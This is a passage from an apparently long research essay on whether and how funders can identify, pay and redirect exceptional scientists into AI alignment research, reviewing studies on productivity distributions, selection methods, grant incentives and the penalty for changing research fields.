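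Luck has a larger effect when each success makes the next more likely, a process Price modeled in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. In a simple version of his model, a newcomer occasionally writes the next paper in a field. Otherwise an existing author writes it, with a probability proportional to the number of papers they have already written. Even though everyone is equally able, a few early papers lead to more, and a few authors end up with far more papers than the rest. The rarer newcomers are, the closer the upper part of the distribution comes to Lotka's inverse-square rule. We therefore can't conclude from Lotka's count that prolific chemists were better chemists.

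Something similar can happen with citations. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), a reply to Sinatra and colleagues, describes earlier research that traced how misprints in references spread from paper to paper and concluded that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. If so, a paper that a few people happen to cite early will gather more citations regardless of its quality. The original copying model, in which success is entirely random, conflicts with Sinatra's results, but the reply argues that a modified version could explain them.

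Sinatra's data count against one kind of compounding. If a big success made people cite everything its author wrote afterwards, later papers should be cited more than earlier ones, and they aren't. The data are less helpful for ruling out advantages that a scientist has from the start and keeps, such as a famous supervisor or a post at a rich university, because these would raise every paper's citations just as ability would. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know where Q comes from, and list education, institution, gender and the size of the research community among the influences they could not separate.

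A high Q could also come from co-authors, since someone with brilliant collaborators will have well-cited papers. The researchers reran their analysis with an algorithm that gave each author a different share of the credit, and the model still fitted with slightly different parameters. Leaving out any one collaborator also made little difference to a scientist's Q. A high Q therefore doesn't depend on a single gifted partner, but it could still reflect a series of good collaborators, as with a physicist who always works in excellent departments.

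Where Q comes from matters a great deal when recruiting scientists for alignment, because a recruit brings their own ability but leaves behind much of what their department, laboratory and reputation in their old field contributed.

### People or measurements?

Psychologists who study work have also argued about whether performance is heavy-tailed. Many assumed that it follows a bell curve, until O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged this in *The Best and the Rest* with data on 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The largest of their five studies covered 490,185 researchers in 54 academic fields. For each field, they counted the articles each researcher had published between January 2000 and June 2009 in the five journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's articles get cited).

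O'Boyle and Aguinis found that a power law fitted better than a bell curve in all 54 fields. On their measure of misfit, where lower is better, the power law averaged about 24,000 and the bell curve more than 44 trillion. The margin is less impressive than it looks, because counts that start at one and have a long upper tail will never look much like a bell curve. The counts started at one because researchers were identified by their articles in these journals, which left out the many who had none.

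Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results might come from the measures used. They set out seven conditions that a measure must meet before it can support conclusions about how performance varies. For example, it should reflect what people do and combine many pieces of behaviour. Their examples of measures without heavy tails include the average time that call-centre workers spend on a call and the points that professional basketball players score per minute on court. Coaches give the best players more minutes, so total points are more unequal than points per minute. Something similar happens in science when funders give successful researchers more money and students.

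Chambers (2016) found that the shape of the performance distribution depends on the measure. Managers' ratings fitted a bell curve, while objective measures fitted an exponential curve, whose tail is heavier than a bell curve's but lighter than a power law's. The ratings are weak evidence that performance follows a bell curve, since employers often tell managers to spread their ratings along one. O'Boyle and Aguinis had excluded such ratings for this reason. Daniel and Todd give the dispute little weight because they consider its broad conclusion, "it depends", obvious and distrust the statistics behind the more specific claims.

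Beck's standard is better for judging whether people differ in ability. A funder of alignment research cares about results, which favours O'Boyle and Aguinis's approach, but there is no agreed way to convert citations into results. If a paper's or a career's value to the world rose with the square of its citations, the top 1% of Sinatra's physicists would account for about 26% of the value instead of 7%. If value rose only with the square root, they would account for about 3%, which is less than the figure for cooks.

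### What a funder can know in advance

All these shares describe differences in results people have already produced. Daniel and Todd call these ex post differences and distinguish them from ex ante differences, which somebody could have predicted beforehand. A funder can only pay for ex ante differences.

People's results can be far more unequal than their expected results. Lottery winnings are extremely unequal, but a person with two tickets can expect to win only twice as much as a person with one. The same can be true of work. Suppose performance is intelligence multiplied by luck, where intelligence follows a bell curve and luck is lognormal. Performance will then have a heavy tail and intelligence will predict it, but the predictions will follow a bell curve because the heavy tail comes entirely from luck.

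The table shows how much output a funder could lose because of this if output is lognormal. The last column is for a funder who picks the 1% of researchers who score highest on a measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of their later output.

| Standard deviation of log output | Output at the top-1% threshold, as a multiple of the median | Share produced by the actual top 1% | Share produced by the 1% picked in advance |
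|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 9% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 33 | 20% | 6% |
| 2.0 | 105 | 37% | 9% |

In the third row, the actual top 1% produce 20 times as much per head as the average researcher, while the funder's picks produce about six times as much. Those picks are excellent value at twice the average salary, but the funder would do better to hire more people if each pick required ten times the average salary.

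Daniel and Todd found the clearest evidence of heavy-tailed ex ante differences in science, where researchers' early citations help to predict their later citations and prizes. They guess that such differences are common in other complex work, but say this relies more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. The review left them slightly less confident than before. Todd's summary for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), concludes that people often underrate the importance of these differences, but also often oversell them. A popular claim is that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations as the other 90%. In Sinatra's data this is roughly true per person, but the top 10% get only about a third of all citations.

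### Alignment researchers

None of these measurements comes from alignment, where direct evidence is thin. Tao's defender on LessWrong suggested a thousandfold difference, which is far larger than any in the physicists' citations, though citations might badly understate the value of the very best work. METR's high salaries aren't conclusive evidence of large differences either, since they may reflect only a shortage of competent people.

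Sinatra's method would not yet work for technical AI safety, because it requires people with long publication records and ten years of citations for each paper. The field doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, so at least half the people in it had been there for three years or less. The top 1% of a field of about 600 is also only six people, too few to show the shape of the distribution's tail. Citations may be a worse guide than in physics if replications are as rare as Navaie's small sample suggests, because researchers can cite a claim many times before anyone checks it.

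Alignment researchers could differ more in output than physicists do. Yudkowsky in effect adds a ninth item to Shockley's list, the ability to tell without a decisive experiment that an idea won't work, and supposes that almost everyone scores close to zero on it. If he is right, a few people would produce nearly all the progress. But a physicist's publication record might reveal very little about this ability, because experiments and other physicists would have caught most of the bad ideas.

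## Predicting who will be an exceptional researcher

A funder who hires people before they have produced results has to rely on early measures such as test scores, interviews or trial projects. How much a measure helps depends on its predictive validity, which is its correlation with later performance.

### The selection formula

The expected gain from selecting people is

gain = r × z × s

where r is the predictive validity, z is how far the selected group's average score lies above the average of all candidates (in standard deviations), and s is the standard deviation of performance.

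Suppose output is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. On any measure that follows a bell curve, the top 1% of candidates score an average of 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the measure predicted log output perfectly, the typical person selected would produce e^2.67, or about 14, times as much as the median candidate. If its validity (its correlation with log output) were 0.4, the average gain in log output would be 0.4 × 2.67, or 1.07. The typical person selected would then produce only about three times as much as the median candidate, and about one in eight would produce less than the median.

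Being choosier helps less than finding a better measure. With a measure whose validity is 0.4, taking the top 0.1% instead of the top 1% raises typical output from 2.9 to 3.8 times the median. If the funder still takes the top 1% but raises the validity to 0.6, typical output rises to 4.9 times the median.

The formula also explains why the top scorer is often not the best performer. An extreme score usually reflects some luck, or some skill that helps on the test but not in the job. With a validity of 0.4, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates will typically rank about 100th in output, and the best performer will typically have ranked about 100th on the test. Only about 9% of the people in the top 1% on the test will be in the top 1% for output.

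### Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, using databases of mathematics PhDs, papers and citations. They started with contestants instead of successful mathematicians, so their data include people who left mathematics.

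About 22% of the contestants earned a PhD in mathematics. Each additional point scored was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a PhD, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. Scores on harder problems were better predictors than scores on easier ones. Among people with mathematics PhDs, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the top ten programmes.

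That ratio is impressive, but the sample contained only about nine Fields medallists. Even if all nine had won gold at the Olympiad, they would make up about one in 40 of the gold medallists. High scores may also have helped people get into better universities, a possibility that Agarwal and Gaule raise.

Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than those from high-income countries, 26% of whom did so. They also produced about 29% fewer papers and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56%, but those figures are differences in logarithms (after adding one to each count). In the same analysis, coming from a low-income country was associated with as large a drop in papers as scoring 12 points lower.

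Some of the gap could come from motives, if contestants in poorer countries more often use the Olympiad to get into a good university than to start a mathematical career. Agarwal and Gaule cannot separate this from the effects of worse universities and less money. But a recruiter who looks only at published work will miss some people who were just as good at 18 as those who later became known.

The Olympiad data have two weaknesses as a guide to who will excel at alignment research. Contestants work alone and fast on problems that somebody has already solved, which is unlike research in mathematics and even less like research in a field with few settled methods. The study also measures success only within mathematics, so it counts a medallist who went into machine learning as having produced nothing.

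### Gifted children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the 1970s and has tracked more than 5,000 gifted Americans. Its participants took the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds, at about age 12 or 13. Ordinary school tests cannot distinguish between very able children, who all get nearly everything right.

In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for ability, into four groups by SAT score. More than 25 years later, the highest group had earned more doctorates, published more and obtained more patents than the lowest. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

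In one study, an exam taken in childhood identified people who became about as successful as those chosen by elite universities a decade later. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before they were 13 with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American mathematics, engineering and physical science programmes. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally likely to have tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities. The former graduate students were more likely to hold a patent (27% against 15%), but many of the high scorers had gone into law, medicine or business.

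Most of these people still did not become leading researchers. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning for about four decades and found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. Lubinski and Benbow report 7.5% for 320 participants from the top 0.01%. The proportion was therefore less than twice as high with a cut-off a hundred times stricter, though the comparison is rough because the groups differ in age and some of the 320 qualified on verbal ability.

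People sometimes overstate what the study shows about prediction. Scores at 13, including a test of spatial ability, accounted for 18% of the variance in participants' creative outcomes 35 years later. Those outcomes were the fields in which people had published or patented something, not how good their work was, and the calculation covered only the 160 of 563 participants who had done either. The talent searches also offered high scorers summer courses in which they could complete a year of high-school algebra in three weeks, so some of their later success may have come from that help.

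### Graduate admission tests

Universities choosing PhD students have much the same problem as a funder of alignment research. Many have used the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test of verbal, mathematical and writing skills. *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon and Litson, 2023) combined 208 studies and found that scores explained 2.25% of the variance in students' outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of 0.15.

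Studies of research output have been even less encouraging. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) examined 280 PhD students at the University of North Carolina. GRE scores, grades, previous research experience and interviewers' ratings did not predict how many first-author papers a student would publish. Recommenders' ratings did a little better. On a scale from 1 ("exceptional") to 5, students with three or more first-author papers averaged 1.60, and those who had only been minor authors averaged 1.93. But students with no papers averaged 1.82, and their difference from the most productive group was not statistically significant. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) also found that GRE scores did not predict first-author papers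 among students at Vanderbilt University.

These studies could observe only students who were admitted. The North Carolina programme received about 1,300 applications a year for a class of about 85. When everyone in a sample has a fairly high score, their scores differ less and predict less, an effect called range restriction. If a test has a validity of 0.4 among all applicants, its correlation with performance falls to about 0.18 among the 10% who score highest. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* makes this objection and gives the example of a study in which men who dropped out of science PhDs had a higher average mathematics score (742 out of 800) than those who finished (723). Both averages were high, so the study could reveal little about people with low scores.

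Admissions committees usually accept a low-scoring applicant only if something else about the application is impressive. The low scorers in the programme are therefore unusually strong in other respects, which can also hide the test's value. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, lists range restriction and this type of bias among the errors in a paper that found the GRE useless for predicting who would finish a physics PhD.

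One programme at Vanderbilt collected GRE scores but ignored them when choosing students. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) found no link between these students' scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and their success. This largely answers the complaint about range restriction, though a student admitted with a score in the first percentile presumably had other strengths. The GRE may help screen a broad pool of applicants, but these studies give little reason to think it can identify exceptional researchers.

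An alignment organisation could easily misread its own records for the same reasons. If it hires people who do well on a difficult test, it will probably find that test scores barely predict which of its staff do the best work. The organisation would be wrong to conclude from this that it could drop the test.

### Interviews, work samples and ability tests

Corrections for range restriction can also be too large. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. They adjusted their estimates upwards for range restriction. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why their 2022 reanalysis produced lower estimates. About 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, most of whom had been hired by other methods, so range restriction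 was probably slight. Earlier reviewers had nonetheless applied a large correction taken from studies of job applicants.

The last column of the table applies the selection formula to the 2022 estimates, assuming that they would hold for the logarithm of research output and that this logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Typical output of the top 1%, as a multiple of the median |
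|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale. The validity of these interviews averages 0.42, but Sackett and colleagues expect most validities to fall between 0.18 and 0.66. Ability tests may have an even lower validity than the table shows. A later review of 113 studies from this century put it at 0.23, perhaps because modern jobs involve more teamwork.

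These numbers are for overall performance in ordinary jobs, and ability may matter more in research. Sackett and colleagues say that ability tests are very good at predicting how well people learn, which matters if the recruit is a physicist who has to master a new subject. Some psychologists also think the new estimates are too low. Oh, Le and Roth argue that range restriction can be substantial even among existing employees, though Sackett and colleagues think the conditions for this are rare.

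Employers can make better predictions by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate that a combination of six, including structured interviews, ability tests and questionnaires about a candidate's past, has a validity of 0.61. Without the ability test, the validity is still 0.56. At 0.61, the typical person in the top 1% of scores would produce about five times the median, which is useful but far below the 14 times that a perfect measure would give.

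### Trials and fellowships

Work samples and tests of job knowledge suit candidates who already know the job. A promising topologist who has never read an alignment paper would do badly on both. An organisation can get around this by paying for a trial period or a mentored fellowship, in which newcomers learn the field while experienced researchers watch them work.

One example is the Anthropic Fellows Program, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes as a four-month fellowship in empirical AI safety research. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and UK AISI pitch projects to the fellows. Each project is designed for one or two people with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Baig led the work on *TASTE* while he was a fellow.

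Even if pay, supervision and computing for a trial of this kind came to $250,000 per person, a funder could try out 20 people for the price of one of Colbourn's $5 million fellowships. If four months of observation had a validity of 0.6 (a guess, close to the estimate for the six combined methods), whoever did best in the trial would typically produce about three times the median. A funder would get the same result by picking from the top 1% on a test with a validity of 0.4, but the trial would also yield four months of research from each of the other 19 people.

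Successful former fellows do not prove that a programme selects well, since the applicants it rejected might have done just as well with the same mentors. To find out, a programme could admit some borderline applicants at random, or follow the careers of those it turned away.

### Do the judges agree?

Mentors and interviewers have to recognise good work. Yudkowsky's complaint about paying geniuses was partly that funders couldn't do this. Baig and colleagues collected some of the first direct evidence on whether alignment researchers can recognise good work.

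Baig and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write 135 proposals for safety research, three for each of 45 questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used these scores to test whether AI models could pick the proposal an expert preferred from each of 92 pairs. They estimated that other human experts would match the expert's choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the rest were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

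The 77% applies only to easy cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. Across all the initial judgements, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, since a researcher's revised preferences matched those of the other pair of researchers 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher was strongly confident, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. Baig and colleagues also report a more conventional measure of agreement on the final test, which is 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals.

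If scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two judges' scores. If they agree only because both can partly see a proposal's real quality, each judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.3 with that quality. For the average score of four independent judges, the correlation with quality would be about 0.54. If the judges share mistaken preferences, both estimates of the correlation with quality are too high.

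They may also be too low, again because of range restriction. Several rounds of automated filtering had removed the worst proposals before anyone read them. Real applicants probably differ much more. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. More time would presumably have prevented the 17% of disagreements that arose because somebody had misread the text.

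It would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models, or the 21% that came from researchers weighing a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. A funder choosing between two strong candidates may therefore learn little from one expert's preference, even if that expert has read everything carefully. Asking several experts separately and averaging their scores would help, and so would funding both candidates for a few months, if the funder can afford it.

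## Whether money changes what top scientists work on

MIRI's advisers thought that money would not get people of Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. Economists have good data on how professors respond to money, but the evidence on people like Tao is limited to individual cases.

### The price of a small change

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to move biomedical researchers from one topic to another. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs open competitions, in which scientists can propose almost anything. It also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a topic the NIH has chosen, such as new technologies for studying the microbes in the human body. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps, so the topics tend to be ones that scientists have neglected.

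To measure how far each call was from a scientist's past work, Myers used an algorithm that finds related medical articles. It gives each topic in a document a weight, which is high if the document mentions the topic often and other documents rarely do. The similarity of two documents is then

similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in the first × weight in the second)

so two texts score highly if both dwell on the same unusual subjects.

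Myers paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the calls they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. He then estimated what made an application more likely. Money is awkward to study this way because a large pot also attracts rivals, who put other people off. Myers therefore first predicted everyone's chance of applying, added up the predictions to estimate how much competition each scientist would expect, and fitted the model

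chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money + d × expected rivals

with further adjustments for differences between scientists and between calls.

The similarity between a call and a scientist's recent work mattered far more than money. In one version of the model, a call one standard deviation closer to that work raised the chance of an application by 0.175 percentage points, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 0.041. The average chance was 0.055%. Ignoring the rivals would have made money look about 40% less effective. Most of the response to similarity came from the few scientists whose work was already very close to the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

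Comparing the two effects implies that scientists would accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work only if their expected funding rose fourfold. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides by Myers (2024), puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more money buys a 1% fall in similarity. Some sources, such as Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, give a price of $1 million a year, but that figure comes from an early draft.

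One standard deviation is a small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same monkeys would be a very similar project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation less similar, which is the change that carries the fourfold price.

The estimate may be too high if scientists disliked the neglected topics for reasons other than the topics' distance from their earlier work. But Myers also found signs of a premium in the size of the awards. Targeted awards were about 9% larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area, and 22% larger when he compared awards to the same scientist. If scientists could change topics without difficulty, more would have applied for targeted awards until the advantage disappeared.

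Nobody in these data moved from biomedicine to a field as remote as alignment, so the price of such a move is a guess. First-year awards in Myers's sample averaged about $400,000, and Colbourn's $5 million is 12.5 times that. If a second step of one standard deviation required another fourfold increase, two steps would require 16 times the average award, or about $6.4 million.

### Whether they stay

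In the slides, Myers answers "yes" to whether the changes persist. But Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, summarised the early draft as finding that many researchers went back to their main interests when the money ended. The disagreement may be partly about timing. The published study covers the five years after the funding decision, and Dinerstein says the targeted grants typically last four, so there was little time to see what scientists did without the money.

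The British study *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) matched grant recipients whose funder had set the aims with similar recipients who had proposed their own. It covered 10,475 recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those whose funder had set the aims changed topic more, but both groups tended to drift back towards their original interests when their grants expired.

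A grant seems to change what scientists work on for about as long as it lasts. That would be fine for a funder who wants a year of a scientist's time, but poor value if a recruit needs two years to become useful and leaves after three.

### Research money and personal pay

Colbourn proposed to pay people, whereas NIH grants pay for research and can't be spent on personal purchases such as a house. Much of a larger grant may also go on the costs of changing topics, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A mathematician has no laboratory to replace, so a dollar of salary might shift a mathematician's research further than a dollar of grant money shifts a biologist's, although the mathematician would still have to give up years of specialised knowledge and a subject they like.

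Grants also do little to change how professors work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham surveyed professors at 150 large American research universities and offered each a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Professors offered larger grants were more likely to say they would expand their existing projects, while those offered smaller grants were more likely to say they would choose projects less related to their current work. But making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

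Myers and Tham also asked how professors would trade money against time. They assumed that the value of a grant is proportional to

amount^γ × duration^(1 − γ)

and estimated γ at about 0.8, so professors value a 1% increase in size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. On average they would give up only about $50,000 to have a grant last another year. Longer grants did make tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on people without tenure. This supports Colbourn's plan to let fellows keep their university posts, since a professor with a job to return to can better afford a year on a problem that may go nowhere.

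Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters mainly because it affects who applies. A funder who advertises money for alignment should therefore expect most applicants to already work on something close to it, such as the theory of machine learning.

The best-known evidence on personal pay is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which tested whether scientists accept lower salaries from firms that let them publish and pursue their own research. Stern compared the job offers each scientist received, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, which would distort a comparison between people. He found that the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less.

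Myers explains the result with a simple model, in which the salary for a job with scientific freedom is

ability × (1 + φβ − α)

where α is how much the scientist values the freedom, β is the extra revenue the firm gets from it, and φ is the scientist's share of that revenue. Without the freedom, salary is simply equal to ability. Suppose α is 0.3 and φβ is 0.1. The job with freedom will then pay 20% less, even though the scientist would have given up 30%. The discount therefore understates how much scientists care about freedom whenever the firm also profits from it.

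An alignment funder faces the reverse of this trade, because it wants the recruit to give up the choice of subject. It should therefore expect to pay extra, though it can reduce the premium by letting the recruit decide everything else, as Colbourn planned to do.

Freedom can also help researchers change direction. In the Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, many who had done so said that their funding had given them "protected space". Myers and Tham describe an earlier comparison of biomedical scientists funded by the NIH with those funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose grants are larger, longer and less restrictive. The Hughes scientists changed direction more often, and published more papers with very high impact and more with very low impact. But the two groups may have differed to begin with. The Hughes scientists also chose their own new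 directions, so these results are not evidence that a topologist given similar freedom would choose alignment.

### Huawei and Renaissance

By 2022 the Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists, who largely kept to their own subjects. One of them, Laurent Lafforgue, left a permanent post at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, a leading research institute near Paris. He had become interested in topos theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, well before he joined Huawei, and he continued to work on it there.

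So a company can hire people at this level, despite what MIRI's advisers might lead one to expect. But Huawei did it by letting the mathematicians continue their own research. Because it offered that freedom together with the pay, we can't tell how much the pay mattered. An alignment organisation that made the same kind of offer might end up funding topos theory instead of alignment research.

Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund, got mathematicians to change what they work on. Its founder, Jim Simons, had run the mathematics department at Stony Brook University, and he preferred to hire scientists rather than people from finance. His early colleague James Ax had won a major prize in number theory. More recently, Abhinav Kumar, who helped find the densest way of packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left an associate professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the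 firm. In Stern's terms, people who join Renaissance sell their freedom, because they give up their subject and the right to publish what they discover in return for very high pay.

This is the best evidence that money can move very good mathematicians to a new subject. But Ax and Kumar were not Fields medallists, and nobody outside the firm knows how many people turned it down. The work itself may also have attracted them. Predicting prices is a hard mathematical puzzle, and traders soon find out whether a prediction has made money. Alignment researchers rarely get such a clear answer, as Yudkowsky objected.

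### Could anyone pay Tao?

If MIRI's advisers meant their claim about mathematicians in general, the example of Renaissance disproves it. The claim is untested for the handful of people at Tao's level, because nobody is known to have made one of them a large, credible offer to work on alignment. Myers's results suggest that enough money would persuade such people, but that it would take a lot. Someone who already has a secure post and plenty of interesting problems may well require more than most.

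The claim also depends heavily on the words "that do not interest them", and interests can change. Shortly before he agreed to join OpenAI, Scott Aaronson reportedly said he might spend a year on alignment for about $500,000, a tenth of Colbourn's offer. Tsimerman has moved into AI safety too. For scientists who are already curious about the field, money may only have to remove an obstacle, such as a year's lost salary or the need to find someone to teach their classes.

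A funder could also make the problem more like the mathematician's existing work. Myers's results suggest that this would work better than raising the offer, and Silverstein and Ganguli's project fits this pattern because it lets physicists use physics. But a funder who changes the problem too much risks paying the mathematician to do the same work as before under a new name, as Huawei's case illustrates.

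Colbourn also answered that people who do not want more money for themselves may want it for mathematics. Simons, for example, spent a large part of his fortune on a foundation that supports mathematics and science. Similarly, when the US government suspended research grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2025, Tao publicly appealed for support for the university's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics. He might listen to a donor who offered the institute several years of secure funding, even if he would not consider a salary offer.

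But the offer would still have to buy Tao's own time, and he might reasonably think he helps mathematics more by spending that time on it. The donor could instead fund students at the institute who want to work on alignment, with Tao advising them occasionally. Students should also cost less to redirect, because they have little past work to abandon.

### Whether pay spoils the work

Even if a mathematician accepts, the money might make them less interested in the problem. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, people work on an enjoyable puzzle, some of them for a promised reward. The experimenter then leaves them alone and records how long they carry on for pleasure. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 such experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. People who were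 promised a reward for finishing the task spent less time on it afterwards, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Unexpected rewards had no such effect, and praise increased people's interest.

These experiments mostly involved children and students, small rewards and short tasks, so they are weak evidence about how a million dollars would affect a professor. They also measured what people did after the rewards had stopped, whereas a fellow on a salary is still being rewarded.

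Evidence from working scientists is more encouraging. *What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) studied scientists and engineers with PhDs in American companies. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge were more innovative, and so were those who cared more about money. The two motives can evidently coexist, although this doesn't show that paying people more would make them more inventive. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) reviewed four decades of research and found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while interest in the task better predicted how well they did it, which should matter more to alignment funders who want rare insights.

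The way a funder pays may therefore matter as much as the amount. Deci and colleagues found no significant loss of interest when people received a reward just for turning up. Colbourn's fellowship, which offers a fixed salary and requires no results, is similar. A $100 million prize for a solution is much closer to the promised rewards that reduced people's interest, so the fellowship is more likely to keep a mathematician thinking about the problem after the funding ends.

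## How established scientists perform after changing field

A mathematician who accepts an offer still has to do good work in a new field. Colbourn expected newcomers to learn alignment quickly and bring fresh ideas. The LessWrong user who was sceptical about Tao doubted that people could apply their talent to alignment after a whole career in pure mathematics. The largest study of scientists who change direction mostly supports the sceptic's view.

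### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each of 25.8 million papers lay from its authors' earlier work. They compared the journals that a paper cited with those its author had cited over the previous three years, using the formula

pivot = 1 − (new · past) / (|new| × |past|)

where "new" and "past" are lists of how often the author cited each journal. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose an author's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times. A new paper that cites B four times and C three times has a pivot of 1 − 160/(50 × 5), or 0.36. If a paper had several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged their pivots.

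A paper counted as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. When the papers were sorted by pivot size into 20 equal groups, the share of hits fell steadily from 7.4% in the group with the smallest pivots to 2.2% in the group with the largest.

Papers with large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1% and the top 0.1% than among the top 5%, which weakens the case for accepting more failures in return for a few spectacular successes. They were also harder to publish. Nearly all the preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) with the smallest pivots were published in a journal within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If unpublished papers count as misses, the 2.2% falls to about 1.5%.

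A high pivot score doesn't always mean a change of discipline. The median 2020 paper, excluding work on COVID-19, scored 0.60. When Hill and colleagues used 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals, only 5% of papers scored above 0.5, though they still found the penalty. A number theorist's first alignment paper would probably score close to 1 on either measure.

Some of the penalty may arise because weaker scientists change direction more often. To account for this, an earlier version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), compared papers by the same person. People's smallest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than their other work, and their largest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. This gap is 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 across all scientists, so differences between people explain about a quarter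 of the penalty. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports the figures as "2.1% more likely" and "1.8% less likely", which makes the effect sound trivial. If 5% of someone's papers are hits, the percentage-point figures imply a 7.1% chance for their smallest pivots and a 3.2% chance for their largest.

If that ratio held for exceptional people, a recruit would need to have been 2.2 times as likely to produce a hit in their old field as an alignment specialist is in alignment to match the specialist after moving. To justify ten times the pay, one of Colbourn's fellows would need to have been about 22 times as likely. A few of Sinatra's physicists might meet that standard, but most of the top 1% would not. This calculation is probably biased against recruits, because it assumes that alignment specialists have the full advantage of long experience in a settled field, and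 alignment is not yet settled.

### Does the move itself do the damage?

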